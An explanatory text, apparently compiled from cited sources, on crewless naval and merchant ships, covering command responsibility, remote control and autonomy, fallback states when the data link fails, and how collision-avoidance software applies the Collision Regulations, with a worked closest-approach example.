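# Crewless ships, naval and merchant: command, responsibility and the role of the human officer

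## Crewless ships and the duties of a ship's commander

A crewless ship sails, by design, with nobody on board. A person may steer it remotely over a data link, software may steer it, or the two may take turns. Navies usually call it an uncrewed surface vessel, or USV. Merchant shipping uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, as does the MASS Code, a safety code that the International Maritime Organization adopted in May 2026 but has not yet made mandatory. Naval and merchant crewless ships already sail, under law and custom that developed around a commander who was on board.

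When a fishing boat closes on the bow of a crewed ship at night, the officer of the watch calls the captain, who comes up to the bridge, looks at the lights and the radar, feels how the ship is riding, and gives a helm order. A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship from which people can run some or all of its functions. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes the kind that a Norwegian-backed research project has been developing, where one crew on land monitors several vessels. Normally the crew's screens show only the most critical information. If a vessel meets difficulty, the crew gets an alert and the screens switch to a fuller view of that vessel. If several vessels have trouble at once, responsibility passes to another shore crew. Unlike a captain aboard a single ship, the people ashore watch several, know only what the sensors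 and the link deliver about each, and may hand one over in the middle of a problem.

### What a commander does

A master commands a merchant ship, and a commanding officer appointed by the navy commands a warship. "Captain" is the everyday word for both, and much of their work is the same.

Before sailing, the commander sets or approves the voyage plan, including the route, the speed and how much room to leave around shallow water. The commander also appoints the officers who will keep the watch and tells them when they must call for help. Anyone on board can be wrong about where the ship is or what another ship is about to do, and the commander can overrule any of them. A merchant master can also refuse the shipowner's orders on a matter of safety. A warship's commanding officer has less freedom to refuse orders, because the ship's tasks come down a chain of command.

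The commander must also help people in distress at sea, as far as this is possible without serious danger to the ship. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) reports that Hung Cao, the acting US Navy secretary, said American forces in the Middle East had used a Corsair II, an autonomous boat from Saronic Technologies, to rescue two helicopter pilots. A crewless boat can evidently pick people up in at least some conditions, so the absence of a crew does not necessarily end the duty. Somebody must still notice the people in distress and decide to divert the boat.

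A naval commanding officer authorises the use of weapons, within rules from higher command, while a merchant master in ordinary trade has no comparable power.

A ship's commander is responsible for the whole command, and the US Navy says so in unusually strong words. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *The Commanding Officer* (2013), the rule begins, "The responsibility of the commanding officer for his or her command is absolute". It makes exceptions to the extent that a competent authority has relieved the officer of that responsibility or the regulations provide otherwise. The rule appeared earlier, with small differences in wording, as Article 0802 in *The Commanding Officer*, the eighth chapter of the Department of the Navy's *United States Navy Regulations* (1990). The interim changes of 2001 and 2002 printed at the front of that edition do not alter the article.

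Article 0802 calls the commanding officer's responsibility "absolute", a word people often quote without the text around it. The next sentence, which makes the officer's authority commensurate with that responsibility, matters more for crewless ships. In effect, the officer answers for everything because the officer can order everything. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a commanding officer who delegates authority to a subordinate remains responsible for the result. Matching responsibility with authority is at least plausible on a crewed ship, where subordinates can hear an order and carry it out. If the "subordinate" is navigation software written by a contractor, and orders must travel over a satellite link that may be down, the officer can have full responsibility with much less than the matching authority.

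The regulations attach absolute responsibility to a post, and on their face they do not seem to require the officer to be on board. Article 0802 is among the provisions for commanding officers in general, and the chapter has a separate section for commanding officers afloat. The general provisions also apply, where pertinent, to aircraft commanders, officers in charge (including petty officers the Navy details to such a post) and whoever is standing the command duty.

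Other parts of the commander's job assume a crew. The 2014 text says commanders should lead by "personal example, moral responsibility, and judicious attention to the welfare of persons" under their control. None of this applies aboard a ship with no crew, though it still applies to the people who run the ship from elsewhere.

### Remote control, supervised autonomy and unsupervised autonomy

"Crewless" only tells us where the people are not. It leaves open who or what is steering.

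Under **remote control**, an operator does a helmsman's work from a distance, giving rudder and engine orders over a link and using cameras, radar and other data from the vessel. Under **supervised autonomy**, software holds the course, detects other vessels and manoeuvres around them, while a person watches and can take over. The designers of Sea Hunter, an early American naval prototype, called this "sparse supervisory control", meaning that a human always observes and can take charge but does not drive the vessel with a joystick. Under **unsupervised autonomy**, the software acts and no human can intervene, perhaps because nobody is watching or the link is down.

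A second set of terms, common in debates about weapons, describes the same thing from the human's side. A human is *in the loop* when the machine cannot act until the person has made the decision, *on the loop* when the machine acts unless the person stops it, and *out of the loop* when the machine acts and nobody can stop it in time. The middle category can be misleading, since a supervisor who has an override button but too few seconds to use it is effectively out of the loop.

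These labels fit single functions better than whole ships. On a hypothetical armed USV, the electrical system might find and clear a fault with no human involved, the navigation software might avoid traffic while a person supervises, and the launcher might stay locked until an officer gives the order. Whether a human is in the loop would therefore depend on the function.

The mode can also change during a voyage. A remote operator might steer a vessel out of harbour, then let software steer in open water. If the link then fails, supervised autonomy becomes unsupervised autonomy without anyone having chosen it. Builders try to prevent this. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026), which relays claims by the American defence firm Leidos, the company's Seahawk can switch to other communication paths if the main one fails, and in testing it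 steered to its waypoints without GPS. These capabilities make an unplanned change of mode less likely but can't rule one out, and during the change somebody has to know who is steering.

A ship steered by software can still have someone on the bridge. *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*, in The Maritime Executive, describes how the 135-metre inland container vessel Letitia left its berth, sailed through ordinary port traffic, avoided other vessels and docked again under automatic control. The skipper stayed responsible throughout and could intervene at any moment. By contrast, many explosive sea drones have nobody aboard, but a remote operator does most of the steering.

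### What sails now

The vessels below differ in size by more than a factor of ten. The column for people on board matters most, because several ships that the press calls uncrewed carry people or recently did.

| Vessel | Length | Task | People on board | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Hunter (US Navy) | 40 m | Submarine tracking, surveillance, fleet trials | None by design; a removable operator station during early tests | More than 2,000 nautical miles under its own control in 2026 |
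| Seahawk (US Navy) | 42 m | Surveillance, submarine tracking | None by design | With a carrier strike group, October 2026 |
| Overlord ships (US Navy) | about 55 m (Nomad) | Trials of autonomy and weapons | Six, as of 2022 | Nomad sold in 2024; Ranger and Mariner in a fuelling test reported that December |
| Defiant (DARPA) | 55 m | Proving that a ship can run without maintenance at sea | None, and no provision for any | Demonstrator; new electrical system announced November 2026 |
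| Magura V5 (Ukraine) | about 5.5 m | Attack with an explosive charge | None | Ukraine's sea drones in combat since 2022 |
| Reach Remote 1 (Norway) | 24 m | Mapping and inspecting the seabed | None | Remotely operated |
| Marit (Norway) | – | Cargo across the Oslofjord | Two | Awaiting final approval to sail without them |
| Yara Birkeland (Norway) | 80 m | Containers from a fertiliser plant | A crew when service began | In commercial service since 2022 |

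Sea Hunter and Seahawk are sister designs from Leidos, slender trimarans of about 145 tons. Seahawk has moved furthest into regular naval service. According to OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026), it moved from prototype to the operating fleet on 14 April 2026, and in the autumn it sailed from California with the group around the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt. According to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*, no uncrewed vessel too large to stow on a ship had deployed with such a group before. Accounts of the departure date differ. The Maritime Executive reports that the carrier left San Diego on 8 October and The Straits Times that it left in late September, while Leidos was already announcing the deployment on 8 September.

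It is unclear whether Seahawk is armed on that deployment, or whether anyone is aboard for part of it. Cao told his audience to "imagine having more guns out there", but the vessel was unarmed when the Navy took delivery in 2021, its current equipment is not public, and OKDIARIO notes that Leidos does not claim it carries weapons. In September the destroyer USS Chafee practised refuelling Seahawk at sea. *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, noted in December 2024 that existing methods of refuelling at sea need people aboard the receiving vessel to handle lines and hoses. The Navy may have solved this for Seahawk, but The Maritime Executive's account does not make clear whether it has.

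The Overlord ships are large vessels that a Pentagon office and the Navy used for trials. One of them, Nomad, was a converted fast support vessel, and another, Ranger, test-fired an SM-6 missile in 2021. They count as uncrewed, but in 2022 each carried six sailors who could do by hand most of what the automation normally did. Carrying them was sensible for a trial, but a long "autonomous" passage with six sailors in reserve is weaker evidence about an empty ship than its mileage might lead readers to think. The same caution applies to Leidos's claim, reported by ExecutiveBiz, of more than 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation across its vessels, because the figures come from the builder and don't include a count of how often a human stepped in.

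DARPA had Defiant built specifically for its No Manning Required Ship programme, with no passageways for people, bunks or galley. The vessel displaces 240 metric tons without its load. In September 2025 it covered more than 1,100 nautical miles of open ocean in five days, an average of about nine knots, and entered and left harbour under its own autonomy system. It also took on water through a fuelling rig with nobody aboard, while people handled the supply end of the hose. After engineering changes over the winter, it returned to sea in February 2026, and in March it was in acceptance trials for new navigation and machinery software.

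How long Defiant could stay at sea is less clear. DARPA gives a design figure of up to a year without human intervention, while MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026) gives up to 90 days. The five-day passage is far shorter than either. Greg Avicola, the programme manager, has called reliability the new hardest problem once nobody is there to fix things, and the choice of a "self-healing" electrical system in November 2026 is consistent with that view. The design also affects command, because there is no bridge from which anyone aboard could take control if the software or the link fails.

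Ukraine's explosive sea drones are far smaller and have seen far more fighting. The Magura V5 is a low, fast boat with a charge of a few hundred kilograms, and its operator typically guides it to a target by camera and satellite link. Ukraine's military intelligence service credits these boats with sinking several Russian warships in the Black Sea, including the missile corvette Ivanovets in February 2024. Most of a commander's traditional duties, such as appointing a watch or planning a return passage, hardly apply to a crewless boat that destroys itself on its target. The decision to attack remains, and a person some hundreds of kilometres away usually makes it.

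Merchant operators mainly want lower costs and a way around a shortage of officers. Krogness cites a 2021 industry estimate that the shortfall would reach about 89,000 by 2026. Reach Remote 1, a survey vessel, does work that once needed a large offshore ship. Cargo ships have been slower to lose their crews, and Yara Birkeland and Marit are both highly automated but still crewed. Yara Birkeland, known as the first autonomous container ship, started commercial work with people aboard and a plan to remove them in stages. Marit was built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard, but according to Krogness it still carries two people, ready to take control, while its owners wait for approval.

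Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*, reports contracts for 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels, ten from each of three builders, at an average of $40 million each. The first should arrive by the end of September 2027. The Navy can't depend on a few specialists to see every vessel in a fleet of that size through its trials, so it will need routine procedures for some things it can still arrange case by case for a prototype.

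Crewless ships raise three questions. The first is who holds the post of commander, with its legal powers, when nobody is aboard. The second is who decides whether the vessel turns, stops or fires, and whether a human makes that choice or has a real chance to prevent it. The third is who is responsible if the result is a collision or an unlawful death. On a crewed ship, the captain is usually a fair answer to all three. On Seahawk, the commander may be an officer in another ship, software from Leidos may make the decisions, and someone else may be responsible for the result.

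## How work is divided between people and software, and what happens when the link fails

Keeping a ship on its route involves several tasks, and on a crewless ship a person may do some of them and software the rest. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines terms for describing this division. A *control action* means acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action. An *agent* is the human or software that performs or supervises a control action. The Code covers cargo ships and excludes warships, but these terms work for naval vessels too.

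The four pieces match the stages in a much older model. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided automation into information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. In their model, each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic. Radar processing might therefore be fully automatic while a person makes every decision to turn, which a single scale from "manual" to "autonomous" can't describe. They also pointed out that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. An officer who used to look out of the window may now have to judge whether a computer's picture of the sea is right.

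The IMO kept the stages but not the levels. It wants a ship's documents to name the agent that performs each function, the agent that supervises it, and where each agent is. The table shows one possible way to divide the work of keeping to a route.

| Stage | Work | Performed by | Supervised by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Measure position, heading, speed and depth | Software on the ship | Separate software that compares the sensors |
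| Analysing information | Work out how far the ship is off its track and where it is heading | Software on the ship | Remote operator |
| Deciding (small corrections) | Adjust the course within set limits | Software on the ship | Remote operator |
| Deciding (change of plan) | Depart from the voyage plan | Master ashore | Nobody |
| Acting | Move the rudder, change engine power | Software on the ship | Remote operator, who can override |

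Deciding has two rows in the table because IMO treats small corrections differently from changes of plan. Software may steer within predefined limits, but it should alert the master when circumstances call for leaving the voyage plan, and should not be able to use a modified plan until the master has approved it. A master who has lost the link can't approve anything, so if the ship is to turn aside to a waiting area on its own, the master presumably has to approve that manoeuvre before the ship sails.

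A table like this still doesn't show whether the remote operator can safely look away. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) makes that the test of autonomy, which it treats as either present or absent. Its example is an ordinary autopilot, which holds a course in the same way on an empty sea and among obstacles. By this test, the autopilot is autonomous on the empty sea, because the operator can leave it alone for a while, but merely automatic among obstacles, where the operator has to keep checking.

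The condition for a safe handover is T_DL > T_MR. T_MR is the longest time the operator may need to understand the situation and take control safely. T_DL is the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it won't need help. The software must alert the operator more than T_MR before it needs help, or the operator will take over too late. An operator who can't reach the ship has a response time at least as long as the outage, so for an hour-long outage the software would have to predict more than an hour ahead. It can't do that in traffic, so the ship needs some other arrangement.

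### The concept of operations

The concept of operations, or ConOps, fixes how work is divided between people and software. IMO makes it the basis of the approval process. For each mode of operation, it should state which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which agents perform and supervise them, and where those agents are. It should also give the criteria and procedure for changing modes during a voyage. A companion document, the task allocation summary, sets out who does what in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, should be able to use this summary to judge how much work the human operators will face and what support they will have.

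A captain on a crewed bridge can reassign jobs with a spoken order, but changing how work is divided on a crewless ship may require consulting the flag state again. IMO gives the example of a remote operations centre approved to control one ship. If the company adds a second ship there, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval.

### From degraded state to contingency plan

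The ConOps also describes what should happen as conditions get worse. It matters here whether a limit applies to one system or to the whole ship.

An operational design domain applies to a single system. For a camera that detects other vessels, it might include a minimum visibility, and the system should be able to detect when it is outside its domain. The operational envelope covers the whole ship, including weather, traffic, geography, connectivity and the division of tasks. If fog puts the camera outside its domain but radar and a lower speed still allow the ship to sail safely, the ship is in a degraded state but inside its envelope. If the radar then fails, the ship has left its envelope and should enter a predefined fallback state, such as lying at anchor. If the fallback state is not enough, for example because the anchor drags, a contingency plan should take over, perhaps with a tug.

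Park and Kim (2025), in *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship*, treat the degraded state as an intermediate stage that gives people time to respond. Working from a draft of the Code, they used a method for finding unsafe interactions between parts of a system, including cases where no single part has broken. The main risks they identified were lost situational awareness, delayed commands, poor coordination between systems, and ship and shore having different information. They did the analysis on paper, so it doesn't show how often any of these happens. It does suggest that a degraded ship can seem safer than it is, because it is still sailing and much of the danger lies in what people ashore don't know about it.

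A fallback state only has to keep risk below an intolerable level; it doesn't have to be the safest state available. Rødseth and Wennersberg explain that this is why the international standard for autonomous ships avoids the phrase "minimal risk condition". IMO sets the same threshold. It also wants fallback states to be testable in advance and, where the risk assessment calls for it, more than one independent state to be available at any time. A planned fallback can become unavailable, for example when an anchorage fills up. *Enhancing Autonomous Ship Safety Through Fallback State-Driven Mission Replanning*, a project proposal from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), would have the ship revise its mission when a planned fallback becomes doubtful.

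The line between "degraded" and "fallback" depends a good deal on how the envelope is drafted. IMO wants the envelope to include all reasonably foreseeable degraded states. A designer who expects short losses of the link can therefore include them, while another may treat any loss as a reason for fallback. IMO's own wording is also somewhat inconsistent. The chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for continued operation at reduced performance, which sounds more like what the previous chapter calls a degraded state.

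### The remote link

IMO asks for a link with enough bandwidth, reliability and resilience, and a short enough delay, for safe operation, with separate requirements for each phase of the voyage and mode of operation. It gives no figures. A single figure for every ship would make little sense, because a ship at 12 knots moves about 12 metres during a two-second delay, which hardly matters in mid-ocean but could matter a lot beside a quay. Without figures, each owner has to make the case to its flag state that its chosen link is adequate. Kasimatis, in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, published by the classification society DNV, lists connectivity and fallback arrangements among the matters that industry and regulators still have to work out.

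The ConOps should also rank data so that the most important data gets through when capacity falls. An order to stop, for example, should outrank high-definition video. The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure, which usually requires more than one path between ship and shore.

A second communications link adds little protection if it depends on the same network as the first. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal US Navy documents, describes how a global Starlink outage in August 2025 left two dozen uncrewed boats adrift for almost an hour during a test off California. A second Starlink terminal on each boat would not have helped. In tests that April, the network had already had trouble carrying the data needed to control several vehicles at once, and the Navy's safety report also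 faulted radios and a network system from two other suppliers. Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk. He may be right about buying the service, but the boats still need a better fallback than drifting when the link fails.

Override means taking control of a function away from the software or remote operator running it. IMO wants the means of override to be simple, immediate and independent of the system they control. But an override from shore has to travel over the link, so it protects against faulty software only while the link works.

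Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, or one centre could order a turn to port while another, working from older data, ordered a turn to starboard. Both the centre and the ship should show clearly which location has control, and a transfer should leave no interval in which nobody has it. This technical transfer is separate from the transfer of legal command from one master to another. Losing the link makes it harder to ensure that exactly one location has control, because a backup centre may not know whether the first centre has lost contact or only thinks it has.

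Sometimes the company should cut the link deliberately. IMO wants a separate mechanism that can isolate a remote operations centre and shut down its communications and control if intruders get in. If no other location can take control, the ship should then enter a fallback state until a secure centre can reconnect.

### Fifty minutes in a traffic lane

A hypothetical crewless cargo ship is doing 12 knots at one in the morning along a traffic lane, a one-way corridor marked on the chart. Software steers and a remote operator supervises. The ship's ConOps allows up to five minutes without a link while the ship is in the lane.

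At 01:00 the satellite link drops. The operator's picture freezes while the ship keeps moving. For the first few seconds, neither the operator nor the ship's software can distinguish a brief interruption from a lasting failure.

By 01:01 the ship's communications system has tried its backup path, which has also failed because both paths share a power supply that has tripped. The link is now outside its design domain, but the five-minute allowance keeps the ship inside its envelope, in a degraded state. At 01:02 the operator telephones the coastal traffic service, which can warn other ships by radio. The ship is already 0.4 nautical miles from its last position on the operator's screen.

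At 01:05 the allowance runs out. The ship leaves its envelope and starts the predefined fallback for this stretch of water, which is to slow to 8 knots, stay in the lane, keep avoiding other vessels, and then hold position in a waiting area beyond the end of the lane, six miles ahead. It should notify the remote operator that it has entered a fallback state, but it cannot because the link has failed. It can still broadcast a warning to nearby vessels.

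A container ship is two miles astern of the crewless ship, making 18 knots. It would have drawn level in 20 minutes if the crewless ship had kept to 12 knots. Because the crewless ship has slowed to 8 knots, the container ship draws level in 12 minutes and passes at 01:17.

The link returns at 01:40, when the crewless ship is more than five and a half miles beyond the position frozen on the operator's screen. IMO wants the override to work at once, but also wants the operator to have ample time and sufficient information before assuming responsibility. These aims conflict after an outage, and how long an operator needs has to be found by experiment. Nothing is urgent here, so the operator leaves the software in control, studies the traffic, and lets the ship reach the waiting area at 01:50.

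*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes an imaginary case in which the link fails just before a remote operator can alter course or speed to avoid a crewed vessel. The crewless ship switches to autonomous operation. The other vessel's crew expect it to follow the collision rules, but it doesn't, and several of them die. The case also mentions rain and salt build-up as foreseeable problems for the ship's cameras. In terms of the four stages, the human had the information but had not yet acted on it. The software had to start again at the first stage, with less time and perhaps a poorer view.

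### Stop, hold position, continue or head for a safe area

Stopping can be dangerous for a ship, though it appeals to engineers because a stationary machine seems harmless. In the traffic lane, the container ship would have reached a stopped vessel in under seven minutes, ignoring the distance the vessel covers while slowing down. A stopped ship also drifts with wind and current, and has little steering until it moves again.

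The same difficulty arises with remotely driven cars. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines the risk that a car that brakes when it loses its connection will be hit from behind, because the following driver cannot anticipate the braking. Ships slow far more gradually, and the officer of a ship astern usually has minutes to react rather than seconds. But that ship is also slow to stop, and in a busy lane it may have little room to turn.

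Holding position is more orderly than drifting because other vessels can plan around a ship that stays in one place. The ship can either anchor or use its engines and thrusters. IMO wants crewless ships to be able to anchor autonomously or remotely during a fallback state. But anchoring requires suitable depth and a seabed free of cables, and the Collision Regulations require ships to avoid it in a traffic separation scheme as far as practicable. Thrusters work in deep water for as long as the ship has power. In a traffic lane, either method leaves a stationary ship where other vessels expect it to be moving.

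Continuing the voyage surprises nearby ships least and is probably the best choice for the first few minutes. The danger grows with distance, because the software must handle each new encounter with nobody able to correct it, and the lane may end at a harbour mouth. The ship must also be able to navigate by itself, which rules out continuing for one that can only follow a helmsman ashore. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites a standard for road vehicles that requires enough self-driving ability to carry out a safe manoeuvre when the link fails. By the same logic, even a ship under pure remote control needs some autonomy for the minutes when the link is down.

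A ship that heads for a safe area, like the one in the example, eventually gets out of the way. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) proposes a second, simpler processor that monitors the main one. If the main processor stops responding or issues dangerous commands, the backup cuts its power, steers for the nearest safe pickup point and informs the control station. The backup is easier to test because it is simple. But the nearest point may be on the far side of the opposing lane, and the simple software would then have to steer the ship across heavy traffic. A network outage could also send many ships to the same small area at once. That is a good reason to consider whole fleets, and EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, includes a fleet's ability to enter minimum risk conditions among its options for controlling collision risk.

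No fallback state is best everywhere, so the ConOps has to specify which to use on each stretch of the voyage. Sources disagree somewhat about how rigid these rules should be. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) criticises systems that halt, wait for a human or follow a fixed script when communication fails, and suggests that AI could take over temporarily and signal how uncertain it is. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a more modest role for AI, in which a model looks at the scene and proposes one cautious manoeuvre, or none, between an alert and a human override. That may well help with hazards that a script doesn't cover. But the method is meant to cover the interval before a human takes over, which could be long if the link is down. A fixed response is cruder, but a flag state can test it before the ship sails. For now, fixed fallback states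 chosen separately for each part of the route seem better, with adaptive software limited to avoiding obstacles.

### Why a warship needs a different fallback

A merchant operator can treat most lost links as accidents, but a navy has to expect an enemy to jam the link, perhaps for days, exactly where the vessel is working.

If a class of naval boats always stops when it loses contact, an enemy can stop them by jamming the link and then tow one away with its sensors and software. Nobody is aboard to resist or to destroy the equipment first. Seizure is a realistic worry, since Iranian forces seized American Saildrone surveillance boats in the Gulf and the Red Sea in 2022, though they later returned them.

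Merchant safety also favours a fallback that is predictable and loudly announced, since other ships can then keep clear. An enemy can use the same announcement to find the vessel. A warship may do better to leave the jammed area in radio silence and make for a rendezvous that its commander chose beforehand, or simply to carry on with its task. Merchant ships nearby then know less about it, and its own collision avoidance has to carry more of the load. Near civilian traffic in peacetime, a navy has every reason to use something like the merchant fallback. It therefore needs at least two sets of instructions, and somebody has to choose between them while the link still works. (What the vessel may do with its weapons during the silence is a separate decision.)

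Safe areas may also be far away. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* quotes Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US chief of naval operations, on the difficulty of repeating Ukraine's success with uncrewed systems across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific. At 12 knots, that distance takes more than 17 days to sail. The mothership may also have sunk, as in the article's headline. A vessel waiting to hear from it will then wait indefinitely unless its instructions include a time limit or another ship to report to.

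On a crewed ship the captain would make many of these choices during the night, or leave them in standing orders. For the cargo ship in the lane, somebody, perhaps in an office a year earlier, chose five minutes instead of two, 8 knots instead of a full stop, and that waiting area. These are a commander's decisions, even if a designer entered them as settings and a flag state approved them. The master on duty at 01:05 couldn't change any of them. Any objection had to come before the ship sailed, from a master who knew the settings and had the authority to keep the ship in port until someone changed them.

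## How software decides to avoid a collision

The cargo ship in the traffic lane had to avoid other vessels for forty minutes with no help from shore. The rules for doing so are the 1972 Collision Regulations, often called COLREG, which came into force in 1977. They apply to both warships and merchant ships, with no exception for a ship with nobody on board. IMO's MASS Code does not change them. Under the Code, an autonomous navigation system should have a means of complying with them and should make timely decisions.

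To avoid a collision, software gathers data from sensors, detects and classifies objects, tracks their movement, works out which ones are a danger, picks the rule that applies, picks a manoeuvre, and carries it out while checking the result. It then repeats these steps, usually within seconds. An error in one step affects the later ones, so even a very good planner will steer the ship into danger if the tracker has put the other ship in the wrong place.

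### From sensors to tracks

A crewless ship needs several kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares seven of them. S-band radar, which uses a longer wavelength than X-band, works at long range and in bad weather, but it separates objects only if their bearings differ by about 1 to 2.3 degrees. At four nautical miles, one degree is about 130 metres, so two fishing boats working side by side may show up as one. X-band radar gives a sharper picture and finds small boats and buoys more easily, but works less well in rain and snow. Lidar, which measures distance with a laser, is accurate to about two centimetres, but only at short to medium range.

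Cameras show colour and shape, which radar can't, but they lose much of that detail in fog, glare or darkness. Thermal cameras help at night. Ships also broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). Weather hardly affects AIS, but a crew can switch it off or send false data, and many small boats don't carry it. According to MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite*, radar can miss small or low objects, especially among wave echoes or at close range. A wooden boat without AIS is therefore hard for nearly all of these sensors to detect on a rough night.

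Once the software detects an object, it must classify it, partly because the legal duty to keep clear depends on what kind of vessel it is and what it is doing. A ship under engine power must normally keep clear of a sailing vessel or one that is fishing. If the software labels a trawler with its nets out as an ordinary motor vessel, it can apply the wrong rule even when it has the trawler's position exactly right.

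The tracker then joins successive detections into a path and estimates the object's course and speed. It must decide whether a new radar echo comes from a ship it is already tracking, a new ship, or a wave. Radar and AIS may put the same ship in slightly different places, and the tracker must merge the two reports or the planner will try to avoid a ship that doesn't exist. Estimating speed well takes several observations, so the estimate is poorest for a small boat detected late and at close range, when there is least time to wait for more.

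### Calculating the closest approach

Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to own ship, and **v** its velocity relative to own ship (its velocity minus own ship's). If neither ship changes course or speed, their separation after time t is |**r** + **v**t|. This is smallest when the derivative of its square, 2(**r**·**v**) + 2t|**v**|², equals zero, which gives:

- time to closest approach: t = −(**r**·**v**) / |**v**|²
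- distance at that time: d = |**r** + **v**t|

The dot product **r**·**v** is negative while the ships are closing, so t is positive. A negative t means the closest approach has already happened. If the two ships have the same velocity, |**v**|² is zero, so the formula doesn't apply and the distance between them stays constant.

Suppose own ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship is 4 nautical miles away, 45 degrees to starboard, heading west at 12 knots. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, **r** = (2.83, 2.83) miles. The other ship's velocity is (−12, 0) and own ship's is (0, 12), so **v** = (−12, −12) knots. Then **r**·**v** = −67.9 and |**v**|² = 288, which gives t = 0.236 hours, or about 14 minutes. At that time **r** + **v**t = (0, 0), so the ships collide.

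Human officers use the same two numbers, the range and time at the closest point of approach. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes a training system in which naval students include both when they fill in the standard report to the captain. The regulations also give a test that needs no computer. A risk of collision exists if the other ship's compass bearing doesn't appreciably change. In the example, the bearing stays at 45 degrees until impact.

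The prediction is only as accurate as the other ship's estimated track. If the software estimates that the other ship is heading five degrees north of west when it is actually heading due west, it can predict a miss of about 320 metres instead of a collision. Software therefore has to treat a fairly wide range of predicted misses as dangerous. The regulations similarly require a risk of collision to be assumed when there is doubt, but they don't define doubt in metres or minutes.

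### Choosing the rule

Two powered ships in sight of each other can meet in three ways. In a head-on meeting, both turn to starboard. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the one it is overtaking. When two ships cross, Rule 15 requires the one that has the other on its starboard side to give way and, if it can, avoid crossing ahead. The other ship, called the "stand-on" vessel, holds its course and speed. In the example, own ship has the other to starboard and must give way.

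Programmers turn these descriptions into sectors. In *Staying on Spec* (2026), an encounter is head-on if the other ship approaches from within 10 degrees either side of the bow, and crossing if it approaches from the right. The rule on head-on meetings covers "nearly" opposite courses without giving an angle, so the programmers chose the 10 degrees. That choice can matter a lot near the boundary, where one ship may class the meeting as a crossing and hold its course as the stand-on vessel, while the other classes it as head-on and relies on both turning.

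Encounters with several ships at once are harder still, because the regulations describe encounters between two vessels. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) notes this and simulates six ships, each of which avoids the vessel with which it first detects a conflict. That worked in the case shown. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) looked for cases where such a scheme might fail, by sending two simulated ships towards a third on paths designed to cause a collision. The avoidance system under test dealt with threats one after another in order of priority, which the study identifies as a potential weakness when several arrive together. A turn that avoids the first ship can put the turning ship in front of the second. The IMO wants avoiding actions that do not create a new situation with intolerable risk, and a system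 that considers one ship at a time has no good way to check for this.

### Choosing and carrying out a manoeuvre

One family of methods, **velocity obstacles**, calculates which of own ship's possible velocities would lead to a dangerously close pass if the other ship kept its course and speed. On a graph of eastward speed against northward speed, these forbidden velocities form a cone. The software picks a velocity outside the cone, usually the one nearest to the planned course and speed. When there are several other ships, each has its own cone, and the chosen velocity must be outside all of them.

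If the ships in the example must stay at least one mile apart, the cone extends 14.5 degrees either side of the line between them, because the sine of 14.5 degrees is one quarter (one mile out of four). Own ship's velocity relative to the other lies in the middle of the cone. As the two speeds are equal, each degree of turn shifts the relative direction by half a degree, so own ship needs to turn by at least 29 degrees. The calculation is very fast, but it assumes that own ship can change velocity at once and that the other ship will hold its course and speed. Some versions allow for uncertainty about the other ship.

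**Model predictive control** takes more computing. The software simulates several possible manoeuvres using a model of how the ship moves, predicts where the other ships will go, scores each manoeuvre, and starts the best one. After a few seconds it discards the rest of the plan and repeats the process with new data.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, use a well-known version in which every candidate is a constant change to the autopilot's course and speed. The software repeats the calculation every five seconds. It chooses the candidate with the lowest total cost, and the total is the plain sum of seven terms:

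| Cost terms | What raises the cost |
|---|---|
| Collision risk | Passing close to another moving vessel |
| Rule compliance | Breaking one of the Collision Regulations |
| Transition | Changing the way of passing another ship partway through |
| Course and speed (two terms) | Departing from the autopilot's planned course or speed |
| Change in course and speed (two terms) | Departing from the previous choice of course or speed |

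The next table applies the closest-approach formulas to some candidates for the 14-minute example. It ignores the time the ship takes to turn or slow down, which a real planner would have to simulate.

| Own ship's action | Closest approach | Time until then | Ship that passes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | 0 | 14 minutes | Neither; they collide |
| Turn 10° to starboard | 0.35 nautical miles | 13 minutes | The other ship |
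| Turn 30° to starboard | 1.04 nautical miles | 11 minutes | The other ship |
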